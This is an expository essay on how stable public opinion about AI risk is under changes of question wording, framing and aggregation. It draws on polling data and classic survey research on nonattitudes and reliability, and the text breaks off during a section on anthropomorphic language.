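# How stable public attitudes toward AI risks are under framing and aggregation

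## What does it mean for opinion about AI risk to be stable?

Public opinion about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is stable to the extent that people would give the same verdict if a pollster came back later, chose other words, or asked about several uses of AI together. Researchers learn about these opinions mainly through surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a database built by a Purdue University laboratory that holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. The risks people have in mind vary widely. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center (2025) asked 1,515 adults who had rated AI's risks to society as high or very high to give their main reason in their own words. Their answers included the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%), inaccurate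 information (18%), loss of human control (17%), misuse such as scams (11%), and job loss (9%).

Two 2025 polls of Americans give some reason to doubt that differently worded questions would give the same picture of opinion about AI. Ipsos (2025) found the country almost evenly split, 42% to 41%, on whether AI does more good than harm. Pew found 50% more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% more excited than concerned. Taken alone, the Ipsos result suggests a divided public, while the Pew result suggests one that leans heavily toward concern.

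| | Ipsos | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | 21 March to 4 April | 9 to 15 June |
| US sample | About 1,000 adults aged 18 to 74 | 5,023 adults |
| What people judged | "Products and services using artificial intelligence" | "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" |
| What they had to do | Agree or disagree that these "have more benefits than drawbacks" | Say whether it makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or "equally concerned and excited" |
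| Result | 42% agree, 41% disagree | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both, 1% no answer |

The answer formats alone could account for a good part of the gap. Ipsos offered a single statement to accept or reject, so people with mixed views had to lean one way or end up among the 17% whom the published shares leave out. Pew offered a middle option, and 38% chose it. If Pew had removed that option and all 38% had chosen excitement, the result would have been 50% concerned to 48% excited, about as close as the Ipsos tie. If they had all chosen concern, it would have been 88% to 10%. The actual split would presumably have fallen somewhere between, but the five-to-one ratio describes only the 60% of Americans who took a side.

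The questions also differ in what they ask for. Weighing benefits against drawbacks is a judgement, while excitement and concern are feelings, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that what people think about a thing, how they feel about it and how they act toward it can come apart. The Ipsos survey contains a useful check on this. Ipsos asked the same American sample whether AI products and services made them nervous, and 64% agreed; 38% agreed that the products made them excited. So a sample that split evenly over benefits leaned toward nervousness by 26 points. Differences between the two firms' samples therefore can't be the whole story. (Since 64 and 38 add up to more than 100, at least a few people agreed with both statements. Pew's format would have sent many of them to the middle option.)

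Two more polls from the same year complicate the picture. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 American adults, also asked about benefits and drawbacks, but specified "for society" and offered "about equal" and "don't know" as answers. Drawbacks were chosen by 36% and benefits by 25%, while 20% said they were about equal and 19% didn't know. In October, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement word for word to 500 adults for *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an online newsletter on public opinion. In that poll, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, and follow-up interviews suggested that respondents were not all picturing the same "AI". The same sentence had produced a one-point lead in spring and a thirty-point lead in autumn. The totals don't show whether opinion moved in those months, the samples differed, or the newsletter's poll made it easier to give no verdict.

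### Attitudes, wording and frames

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, for or against, that researchers assume exists before a survey asks about it. A hospital patient who already dislikes the idea of software reading her scans, for example, has an attitude toward that use of AI. But people with no prior opinion will often answer anyway, and researchers call such an answer a nonattitude. Some surveys let these people say they are unsure. When Pew asked Americans to rate AI's benefits and its risks for society, 15% said they were not sure about the benefits and 11% about the risks.

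A wording effect is a difference in answers that comes from asking the same thing in different words, in a different order or with different answer options. The American polling firm Gallup found an example involving AI in late 2024, although it concerns behaviour rather than opinion. Gallup asked adults whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, and 36% said yes. It also asked the same sample about six common kinds of product that rely on AI, such as navigation apps and streaming services, and 99% had used at least one.

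In most comparisons, something besides the wording has changed too. In 2021 Pew asked how people felt about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a short explanation of what these do. By December 2022 it had dropped both the explanation and the phrase "computer programs". The share who were more concerned than excited went from 37% to 38%. The new wording may have made no difference, or it may have lowered concern while thirteen months of news raised it by about as much. To find out which, Pew would have had to give each version to a random half of the same sample in the same week. It does something similar with the order of the answers, rotating "more excited" and "more concerned" so that both share any advantage of coming first.

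A framing effect is a change in opinion that comes from how someone presents an issue. Scholars have used the term loosely, and Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, complained that the field lacked a consensus on what a framing effect is. For opinion about AI, the distinction that matters most is between two kinds of frame:

- An equivalence frame restates the same facts. One questionnaire describes a program that reads X-rays as right in 95 cases out of 100, and another describes it as wrong in 5 out of 100.
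- An emphasis frame stresses one consideration over others. One questionnaire introduces a law on AI as protection against harm, and another introduces the same law as a brake on innovation.

The two kinds deserve different reactions. Many scholars, Druckman noted, take framing effects as evidence that citizens are incompetent and form preferences on arbitrary information. That charge has force against someone who accepts the X-ray program at 95% right and rejects it at 5% wrong, since nothing about the program has changed. It has much less force against someone who warms to a law after hearing that it protects people. She may have learned something, or remembered something she cares about, and changing one's mind for that reason is perfectly sensible. (It still matters to the pollster, who chose which consideration she would hear.)

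It is often unclear whether two real texts differ only in wording or also in the facts they state. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on human-like wording in which people gave their views on AI before and after reading a packet of news and background material. A sentence in which a chatbot "understands" its user and one in which it "processes" the user's text may refer to the same event. Philosophers disagree about whether the two sentences state the same facts, so it would be hard to call a change of opinion between them reasonable or unreasonable without first settling that question.

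Researchers use two designs to vary such details systematically. In a vignette experiment, people judge a short description of a case, such as a hospital's use of AI, with details varied at random. In a conjoint experiment, people compare or rate profiles made of several features, each varied at random. For example, respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) chose between two proposals for regulating AI that differed in purpose (safety or innovation), author (government or technology firms) and level (national or international).

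### Four tests of stability

The simplest test is to ask the same people the same question twice, in what is called a panel survey. Researchers use the answers to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. If a question about AI risk had a reliability of 0.6, 40% of the variation in its answers would be noise. Random error is hard to separate from real changes of mind, because a different answer a year later may be a lapse or a considered response to a year of AI news.

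Rewording a question tests a different kind of stability. Researchers randomly split a sample in half, give each half a different wording of the same question, and compare the totals, so each person answers only once. A large gap means that a figure such as "50% are concerned" depends partly on the wording, and that another competent team could have published a different figure in good faith.

Pollsters can reframe a question without changing the issue, either by restating the same facts in different words (an equivalence frame) or by raising different considerations first (an emphasis frame). If answers change under an equivalence frame, that is evidence against the idea that people hold a view at all. Changes under an emphasis frame show which considerations matter to people, and perhaps how answers would shift if one side of a campaign dominated the news.

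The last test concerns aggregation. A use case is one specific application of AI, such as searching for tax fraud, and a bundle is a set of use cases in force together and judged as a whole. Surveys mostly ask about use cases. In June 2025 Pew asked how big a role AI should play in ten areas. Majorities wanted it to have at least a small role in five: 74% for forecasting the weather, 70% for finding financial crimes, 70% for finding fraud in benefit claims, 66% for developing medicines and 61% for identifying suspects. In contrast, 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith. But Pew asked each respondent about only five of the areas and never asked about the ten as a whole. Someone could accept AI in the benefits office and in the police station but object to living in a state that used both, and the Pew data can't show how many people hold that view.

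An opinion can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a woman tells Ipsos every month that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and tells Pew every month that she is more concerned than excited about it. Her answers are perfectly reliable, but one sounds favorable to AI and the other unfavorable, and a politician could quote either. She might not be inconsistent, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still worry about it more than they look forward to it.

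### Steady totals, changing people

Published polls usually allow only a weak version of the first test because they report totals, which can stay the same while individuals change their answers. Many are repeated cross-sections, which ask a new sample each time. Even Pew, which draws its samples from a standing panel, publishes its yearly trend as national shares.

Let *a* be the proportion of the public who become "more concerned than excited" between two polls, and *b* the proportion who stop being so. The total changes by *a* − *b*, while the proportion of people who have changed their answer on this point is *a* + *b*. If 10% move in and 10% move out, the total stays the same even though 20% of people have switched. If the total rises by 14 points in a fixed population, at least 14% of people changed their answers, and the actual proportion could be much higher.

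A stable national figure can hide opposing changes in opinion about AI. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). But Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that between 2023 and 2025 the share fell by 9 points to 50% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats. These changes nearly cancelled out in the national figure. Party shares are also totals, so they may hide further changes within each party.

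Totals can also change when no individual changes their mind. Older people die and younger people with different views turn eighteen. A pollster may reach a slightly different mix of people, or change the question. Figures broken down by party have an extra weakness, because people change parties. If some worried Republicans began to call themselves Democrats, concern could fall among Republicans and rise among Democrats even if nobody's view of AI had changed. Anderson and Bishop's figures can't rule this out, though it would take a lot of party switching to explain a drop of 9 points in two years.

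### Who relies on the answers

The stability of opinion about AI risk matters because people act on polls. Dreksler and colleagues note that AI developers can use them to decide what to build, civil society groups can use them in advocacy, and policymakers can use them to write rules. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that public approval and trust affect what policymakers prioritise, and that companies watch for a backlash against their products. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI governance risks losing legitimacy if it ignores what people think.

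Polls are easily treated as mandates, and those of 2025 could have supported almost any side. A government that wanted lighter rules could have cited Ipsos to say that the public was evenly divided, and a campaign for a moratorium could have cited Pew's five-to-one ratio. Both would have quoted their figures accurately. A company selling software to police forces could have cited the 61% who saw some role for AI in identifying suspects. Its claim would have matched the poll question most closely, because it was asking permission for one use. But a government that approved fifty such uses, each because a majority supported it, would be relying on a judgement about all fifty together, which Pew never asked anyone to make.

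## Do people have opinions about AI, or make them up when asked?

A government that relies on majority support for each use of AI assumes that most people had some view of those uses before a pollster asked. Political scientists have doubted assumptions like this since 1964, when Philip Converse argued that large parts of the American electorate had no real opinion even on prominent political issues and answered survey questions more or less at random. The dispute that followed produced many of the tools researchers use to tell attitudes from these "nonattitudes."

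### Converse's panel

Interviewers from Michigan asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The questions covered eight issues, including school desegregation, foreign aid, and whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

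Another way to express this is the correlation between two sets of answers, which is 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 if it predicts it perfectly. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between interviews two years apart. Party loyalty was much steadier over the same period, so the interviewers could evidently get consistent answers about some things.

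Converse had two reasons to doubt that the low correlations only meant people had changed their minds. First, the national totals barely moved, so changes in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Second, people's 1960 answers correlated about as strongly with their 1956 answers as with their 1958 answers. If opinions had been drifting, the four-year correlation should have been clearly lower than the two-year one.

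He proposed instead that the public contained two groups: people with firm views who never changed their answers, and everyone else, who answered at random each time. Researchers can test this "black and white" model. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question three times, and 20 of them have firm views while 80 flip coins. About 40 of the coin-flippers will switch sides between the first interview and the second. Everyone who switched must be a coin-flipper, so among them the correlation between the second and third answers should be 0. The other 60 are the 20 people with firm views and 40 coin-flippers who gave the same answer twice by chance. Among them the correlation should be about one third.

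Converse ran this check on the question about power and housing, which allowed more than two answers and so made his arithmetic more complicated. The model predicted correlations of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the rest, and the actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

The model fits this one question extremely well, but Converse picked the question because he expected it to suit the model best. It was abstract and remote from most people's lives, and little had happened in those years to change anyone's mind about it. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small third group of people who really had changed their minds. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had firm views on power and housing, and that people with firm views were not a clear majority on any of the eight issues.

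The power and housing question resembles many questions about AI policy. Someone might never have thought before the interview about whether government or private companies should control a complicated technology. Converse found steadier answers to questions about racial equality and guaranteed jobs, where people could easily see who stood to gain or lose. If AI follows the same pattern, answers about losing work to AI should be more stable than answers about who should license AI developers.

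### Achen's reply

Achen (1975) applied a different model to Converse's main evidence and attributed the inconsistent answers to the questions. In his account, people do have positions, but vague questions and answer options can produce different answers from the same position on different days. For example, a woman might want private firms to run the power stations and the city to build houses. A question that lumps power and housing together gives her no good way to express these views, so she may agree one year and disagree the next. Achen estimated that this vagueness accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency.

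His model explains the flat correlations as well as Converse's does. If people's true positions stay the same and each interview adds a new random error of the same size, any two interviews will correlate equally, whether they are two years apart or four. So the flat correlations, which seemed to be strong evidence that people answer at random, don't favor either model.

Converse found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted in their interviews gave much steadier answers to the standard question on that issue, approaching the stability of party loyalty. This suggests that question wording alone doesn't explain unstable answers, since it should affect everyone. However, Smith reports that Robert Erikson reanalysed the panel in 1979 and concluded that the evidence ruled out a literal reading of the two-group model. Smith himself thought that attitudes and nonattitudes form a continuum,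 with a good deal of weak and half-formed opinion in between. This seems the most plausible reading of the panel, though it makes it hard to say what percentage of people "have an opinion".

### Separating noise from change

With only two interviews of each person, researchers can't tell random error from real changes of mind, because a correlation of 0.5 between the answers could result from a lot of either. With three interviews they can, given some assumptions, using a method the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. Valera works through the algebra in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*.

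Let *r*12 be the correlation between answers in the first and second interviews, and so on for the other pairs. Let *s*12 and *s*23 be the correlations between people's true positions, which nobody observes. Assume that the question is equally reliable each time, and that people's true positions in the third interview depend on the first only by way of the second. The true correlation from first to third is then *s*12 × *s*23. Random error multiplies every observed correlation by the reliability:

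- *r*12 = reliability × *s*12
- *r*23 = reliability × *s*23
- *r*13 = reliability × *s*12 × *s*23

Multiply the first two lines, divide by the third, and the true correlations cancel:

reliability = *r*12 × *r*23 / *r*13

Dividing *r*13 by this reliability gives the true stability from the first interview to the third:

stability = *r*13² / (*r*12 × *r*23)

Suppose a survey asks the same people a question about AI risk three times, and their answers correlate at 0.5 between the first and second waves, 0.5 between the second and third, and 0.45 between the first and third. The question's reliability is 0.25 / 0.45, or 0.56, and the true stability of opinion from the first wave to the third is 0.2025 / 0.25, or 0.81. These figures suggest that opinions moved rather little and that 44% of the variation in answers was noise, although someone who saw only the 0.45 might conclude that the public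 had largely changed its mind.

The estimates are fragile, though. If *r*13 had been 0.40 instead of 0.45, reliability would have come out at 0.63 and stability at 0.64, which is a noticeably different story. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that such estimates can vary widely from one sample to the next, especially when true stability is low, and that small departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly. Valera applied the method to an environmental attitude scale that 30 Philippine high school students had taken three times, and got a stability above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The assumption of equal reliability also looks doubtful for AI. People who had barely heard of a chatbot in the first interview may have used one every day by the third, and their answers could become less noisy as a result. (A later variant by Wiley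 and Wiley lets reliability differ between interviews, at the price of assuming that the amount of error stays constant.)

The correction also can't settle the argument between Converse and Achen. Suppose all three correlations are 0.4, roughly the flat pattern that Converse found. The formulas give a reliability of 0.4 and a stability of 1. That result is correct if everyone has a fixed view and the question is mediocre, but also if 40% of people have firm views and 60% answer at random. The difference matters a lot to anyone citing polls on AI, because a better question would bring out what nearly everybody thinks in the first case, while most people have no particular view in the second.

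Applying the correction to attitudes toward AI requires surveying the same people at least three times, so repeated cross-sections can't be used. Noise on this scale would also lead some people, purely by chance, to accept several uses of AI when asked about each one separately and then reject them when asked about them together.

### Several opinions at once

Converse and Achen agreed that a person with an opinion on an issue has one opinion. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, dropped that assumption. They started from what they called considerations, meaning reasons for favoring one side of an issue over the other, and built their theory on three axioms:

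- Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues.
- People answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that are on their minds at that moment.
- Which considerations come to mind is partly a matter of chance, and recent thoughts have an advantage.

On this account, a man may call AI harmful in May, just after reading about a voice-cloning scam, and beneficial in June, after a program has spotted a tumor on his sister's scan. He believes both things and answers according to which one he is thinking about at the time, so his answers aren't random, and he hasn't really changed his mind.

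The theory also explains how people's answers can change when their views haven't. Suppose four fifths of a woman's considerations about AI are unfavorable, and she answers based on the first one that comes to mind. She will give the same verdict in two interviews only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If three considerations come to mind and she goes with the majority, the figure rises to 81%. So people who think about an issue a lot should give steadier answers. Early research didn't find this, but later studies that tested people's political knowledge did.

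Much of the evidence comes from a 1987 study in which interviewers spoke to 457 Americans in May and 360 in June, and asked what came to mind when they considered policies such as government job guarantees. One respondent, a teacher, emphatically wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention the schools. When interviewers asked for people's thoughts right after they had answered, 36% to 48% showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue. When they asked beforehand, which made people search their memories harder, about 75% did. Among the people questioned afterwards, those whose remarks all favored the same side repeated their answer in June 87% to 96% of the time. Those whose remarks were evenly split did so 50% to 59% of the time, as the theory predicts, although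 there were only 7 to 11 such people on each issue.

People were often unaware of the conflict. Mixed remarks within a single interview barely helped predict who would change their answer, and Zaller and Feldman could see the conflict only by comparing the two interviews. The teacher sounded sure both times. If that holds for AI, asking people how certain they are may do little to identify the answers that would change.

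The theory also explains the effects of question order better than Achen's does. Random error should push some people one way and some the other, but certain changes to a questionnaire push answers mostly in one direction. In a Cold War survey, half of a sample of Americans were asked whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, and 37% said yes. Interviewers first asked the other half whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, and 73% then said yes to the communist reporters. The earlier question had presumably made people think about fairness.

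One of its predictions failed: if extra thought brings more considerations to mind, people who stop and think should give steadier answers, but they didn't. Among the least politically aware, the correlation between May and June answers on aid to Black Americans was 0.53 for those who had to discuss the issue first and 0.79 for those who just answered. The comparison is imperfect because the second group was explicitly allowed to say they weren't interested. In that group, 38% of the less aware members gave no opinion, against 4% in the first group, so many of the people with the weakest views were missing from the second group's answers. But psychologists have also found that asking people for reasons can make their reported attitudes worse at predicting what they do. It would be unwise to assume that making people reason about AI for a minute first gets a pollster closer to the public's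 real view.

### Opinions about laws that don't exist

The most direct way to test whether people make up opinions is to ask them about something that doesn't exist. In 1947 the marketing researcher Sam Gill reported in the magazine *Tide* that 70% of respondents had an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, which he had invented. Some thought it would be a good move for the United States, and others thought it should be left to the individual states. Textbooks often repeat the story, but Gill's article didn't give the size or make-up of the sample or explain how hard the interviewers had pressed for an answer. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for documentation decades later, found none, and concluded that the story should count as an anecdote.

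Better studies have found the same effect, but smaller. Smith reports that George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and 33% took a side. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real laws so obscure that almost nobody could have known about them, and 26% to 31% offered a view. So perhaps a third of people will judge a law they can't know anything about.

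Most of the people who did answer had some basis for their choice, though others picked blindly. One of the laws Schuman and Presser asked about was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents guessed from its name that it would fight inflation, and supported it because they wanted less inflation. Smith thinks that this kind of inference is common, and that respondents only rarely mistake the law for one they have heard of.

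Someone who works out an opinion from a name will probably work out the same one next year, which complicates every test of stability. Suppose a poll asks about a "Frontier Model Accountability Act", and a man who distrusts large companies says yes because he hears "accountability". He would say yes again in two years, and his answer would fit with his other views. Under Heise's correction he would count as having a stable attitude, but that attitude is toward large companies rather than AI.

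People who feel they ought to have an opinion are among the most likely to invent one. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of people in Britain would evaluate policy issues that didn't exist. Earlier American studies had found this mostly among the less educated. In the British data, it was more common among people who said they were interested in politics, especially when the interviewer had asked about their interest first. Presumably it is harder to admit ignorance just after claiming to follow the subject. People who knew more about politics were less likely to do it, though that effect was weaker. A later study by Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green, described in the online magazine UnHerd, asked people whether they had heard of new political parties, some of them made up, and again found that paying close attention to politics didn't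 guarantee accuracy.

### Who says "don't know" about AI

People who decline to answer questions about AI aren't a random sample of the public. In *A Bourdieusian theory on communicating an opinion about AI governance*, Binst, Bircan and Smets (2025) studied this using the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Their main sample was 27,382 people from the 2019 round, which included four questions on governing AI. People in higher social positions were more likely to give an opinion, as were those who saw themselves as belonging to a higher class, those who felt that politicians listened to them, and those more familiar with politics, science and technology. Binst and colleagues favor an explanation from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, that people learn from their social surroundings whether they are entitled to have opinions on a subject like this, and that those whose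 opinions rarely have much influence have less reason to form any.

Researchers often drop people who don't answer. In one earlier analysis of European attitudes to AI, missing answers reduced the sample from 27,901 to 16,672, a loss of 40%. A headline figure calculated this way reflects the views of people who are better off and more confident than the public as a whole.

The people who answered may not all have had opinions. The British results on invented issues suggest that people can feel entitled to an opinion without having one, and some of the confident Europeans may have answered for the same reason as the politically interested Britons. Adding an invented AI law to the European questionnaire would help to show how many.

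The share of "don't know" answers also depends heavily on the questionnaire. According to Smith, offering "don't know" as an explicit option typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 points. In a 1978 experiment, the share of Americans who did not place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative was 4.7% when the interviewer didn't mention the option and 22.4% when the interviewer did. The shares who were unsure in the 2025 Pew and YouGov polls, 11% to 19%, are therefore hard to interpret by themselves, because a different layout could have changed them by more than they differ from each other.

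Even well-measured "don't know" answers come from at least two groups: people who have never thought about the matter and people who have thought about it and are torn. Smith estimates that the torn group makes up a third to a half of those who don't take a side. The closest case to AI is probably a national survey on wind energy, in which interviewers judged that 45% of the "don't know" answers came from ambivalent people. If the same were true of the 15% who told Pew they weren't sure about AI's benefits, only about 8% of Americans would have lacked a view of them. But some people without a view will have picked an answer anyway, so the true share without one could easily be higher than 15%.

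### One attitude or twelve?

If people had a single underlying attitude to AI, someone who liked one application would tend to like the others. Converse called this kind of connection between opinions "constraint" and found much less of it in the general public than among candidates for Congress. Researchers look for it in opinions about AI using factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. Each group suggests a "factor", something its questions have in common.

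Urbina and Smirnov (2024), in *The Nature of Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Among Mass Publics*, analyzed more than 50 questions that Pew asked over 5,000 American adults in November 2021. The questions were mainly about facial recognition, driverless vehicles and the algorithms that moderate social media. Twelve factors were needed to account for about 60% of the variation in answers, and the correlations between them were mostly low to moderate. The answers on facial recognition alone split into four factors: public surveillance, concerns about bias, policing, and commercial uses.

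Twelve factors is a rough count. Urbina and Smirnov chose it with two standard rules of thumb, and one of them, the Kaiser criterion, is known for keeping too many factors. But even six would be hard to reconcile with a single attitude for or against AI.

People's wider values predict their views of AI to some extent. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults about six uses of AI, from medical diagnosis to weapons. They found that individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and skepticism about technology were important influences on attitudes. Their model assumed that values shape views of AI and not the reverse, which is reasonable, but a single survey can't establish it. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed World Values Survey answers from 40,960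 people in 24 countries who had said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor overall and among the leading predictors in every country.

This rules out everyone answering at random, because random answers can't be predicted. Most people could still be answering at random, since answers can correlate at 0.4 even when 60% of people do. The link with wider values also doesn't show that the others had thought about AI. Someone who has never considered the subject but generally likes new technology can infer an answer on the spot, as people did with the Monetary Control Act, and this would produce the same correlation with optimism about science.

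People's other values also leave most of their disagreement about AI unexplained. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into eleven groups by those values, without using their views of AI, and the share who thought AI was good ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups. Most of the variation was within groups. Flanders and Nungsari cite Converse's work as a reason to expect this pattern.

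A long list of loosely connected factors may not be a sign of weak opinion. A person can want the police to use facial recognition to find a murder suspect and object to a supermarket using it to follow shoppers around. The software may be identical, but the purpose, the organisation and the chance of redress are different. Someone who judged both uses the same way would arguably have thought about them less. On this view, the four factors for facial recognition reflect sensible distinctions that a single question about "AI" would not capture.

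Zaller and Feldman offer the less flattering explanation. Questions about the same topic usually sit together in a questionnaire, and whatever the first one brings to mind is still in mind for the next. If a woman thinks of wrongful arrests when she reaches the policing questions, her answers will all lean the same way and look like a factor. Next month she might think of a kidnapped child, and they would all lean the other way. A single survey can't distinguish this from a considered view of police technology, but a panel could, because considered views would put the same people at the same end of each factor every time. Converse argued similarly that if ordinary people simply combined their opinions in unusual ways, each person's combination should have lasted from one interview to the next, and in his data it didn't.

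He also found that among people with firm views on both issues, the correlations were much closer to the strong ones among candidates for Congress. If the same comparison for AI showed the twelve factors shrinking to two or three among people who follow the subject closely, most of the public's distinctions would probably come from not having connected the issues. If the factors survived, they would look like real judgements about different things. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found a hint of the second possibility when they also surveyed 425 students who had just finished a graduate course in AI. The students' views were more nuanced than the public's. They were more supportive of using AI, but no more supportive of regulating it.

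## How much do wording and framing change the answers?

Zaller and Feldman proposed that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations are on their minds. If so, pollsters should be able to change the answers by changing the wording or supplying a consideration. Experiments on attitudes toward AI confirm this, but the size of the change differs widely by question. A one-sided article can shift opinions about AI's effects by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out answers are), enough to move someone in the middle of the public past about 19% of other people. The same kind of article shifts support for regulating AI by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to pass about 4%.

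### The six-month pause

In the spring of 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. When YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about it in early April, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed one. But the question mentioned the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity" and gave no opposing argument. A few days later YouGov randomly assigned each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings.

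| Wording | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause, with no mention of the letter | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| The original: the letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| The original plus critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% | 75% |

YouGov's test was too small to establish its conclusion that wording had little effect. Only about 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error on the gap between two versions is at least 7 points. The letter could have added 10 points to support, or nothing. The test does show that the letter didn't create the majority, because 57% supported a pause without hearing about it.

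Support under the original wording fell 8 points between YouGov's two polls, more than the gap between any two wordings. By the second poll, YouGov had changed the questions that came before this one and switched from surveying adults to surveying adult citizens, and the letter was no longer fresh news. Any of these changes could have contributed to the drop.

Later that month Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 Americans a more neutral version of the question on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It mentioned only "some" technology leaders, noted that others disagreed, and let people say they were neutral. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed and 20% neutral. Among those who took a side, 67% supported a pause. Support therefore ranged from 51% to 69% over a few weeks, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one every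 time. These polls show that more Americans wanted a pause in 2023 than opposed one, but they don't reliably show that seven in ten wanted one.

### Larger gaps between polls

Polls by different organisations can differ far more than YouGov's three versions did. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm and 46% about equal amounts. In April, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile robots. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so.

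Only part of this 39-point gap comes from the questions. Monmouth and Rethink Priorities also asked, in nearly identical words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55% in favor and Rethink Priorities 70%. That 15-point difference must come mostly from the samples and the three months between the polls. If those contributed as much to the good-and-harm gap, wording and answer options would account for about 24 points. This estimate is crude because they may have contributed more or less.

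Questions about human extinction give an even wider range of figures, because they ask for different things. In both of its April polls, YouGov found 46% of people at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, despite changing much of the questionnaire in between. It also found that 44% thought this at least somewhat likely, with no time limit. When Rethink Priorities set a limit, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. When people had to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI. 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. The same person could easily be among the 46% who were concerned about extinction, the 72% who worried little or not at all, and the 96% who picked a cause other than AI.

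### "AI" or "algorithm"

Much of the software that polls call AI has other names. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten of them, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model". They showed each of 397 people, mostly British, just one term. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the technology seemed and 18% in how capable it seemed.

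But when the same people compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, the term made no significant difference. Average ratings on a five-point scale varied by less than 0.2 points across the ten terms and by 1.8 points across the tasks, with weather forecasting at the top and diagnosing mental illness at the bottom. So poll results probably depend much more on which use of AI the question covers than on the term used for it. Langer and colleagues caution that the explicit comparison may have led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

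Their other experiment did find effects on trust and fairness. It had 622 people read about a system that either assigned a worker a maintenance job in a factory or evaluated his calls in a customer service center. People thought the system fairer and trusted it more when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". But "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any term for evaluating the worker and the worst for assigning him work, so a term that improves ratings for one task may lower them for another. The terms had no effect on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just. Langer and colleagues suggest that the quirks of individual questions average out over several, which would make polls that ask only one question more sensitive to wording. The experiment split its participants into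 14 groups of about 44, too few to measure small differences well.

These names are the closest thing in this research to an equivalence frame, since the story about Chris stayed the same. They aren't perfectly equivalent, because a reader could reasonably think a "statistical model" is different software from an "artificial intelligence".

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 Americans read about recent advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. One group read about AI advances and the other about scientific advances without AI. People trusted the AI advances less, and the gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. But the groups read about different inventions (the AI group's dating example was romance with a chatbot), so the word "AI" may not be what lowered their trust.

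### Human-like language

Critics often object when journalists and companies describe AI in phrases that make software sound like a person. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tested the effect of such phrases on 815 Americans recruited between January and May 2026. Four groups read seven or eight pages about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems like Netflix's. Each text came in a human-like version and a plain one. For example, the human-like version described models that "behave in ways" theory doesn't allow, while the plain one described models that "exhibit patterns" which challenge it.

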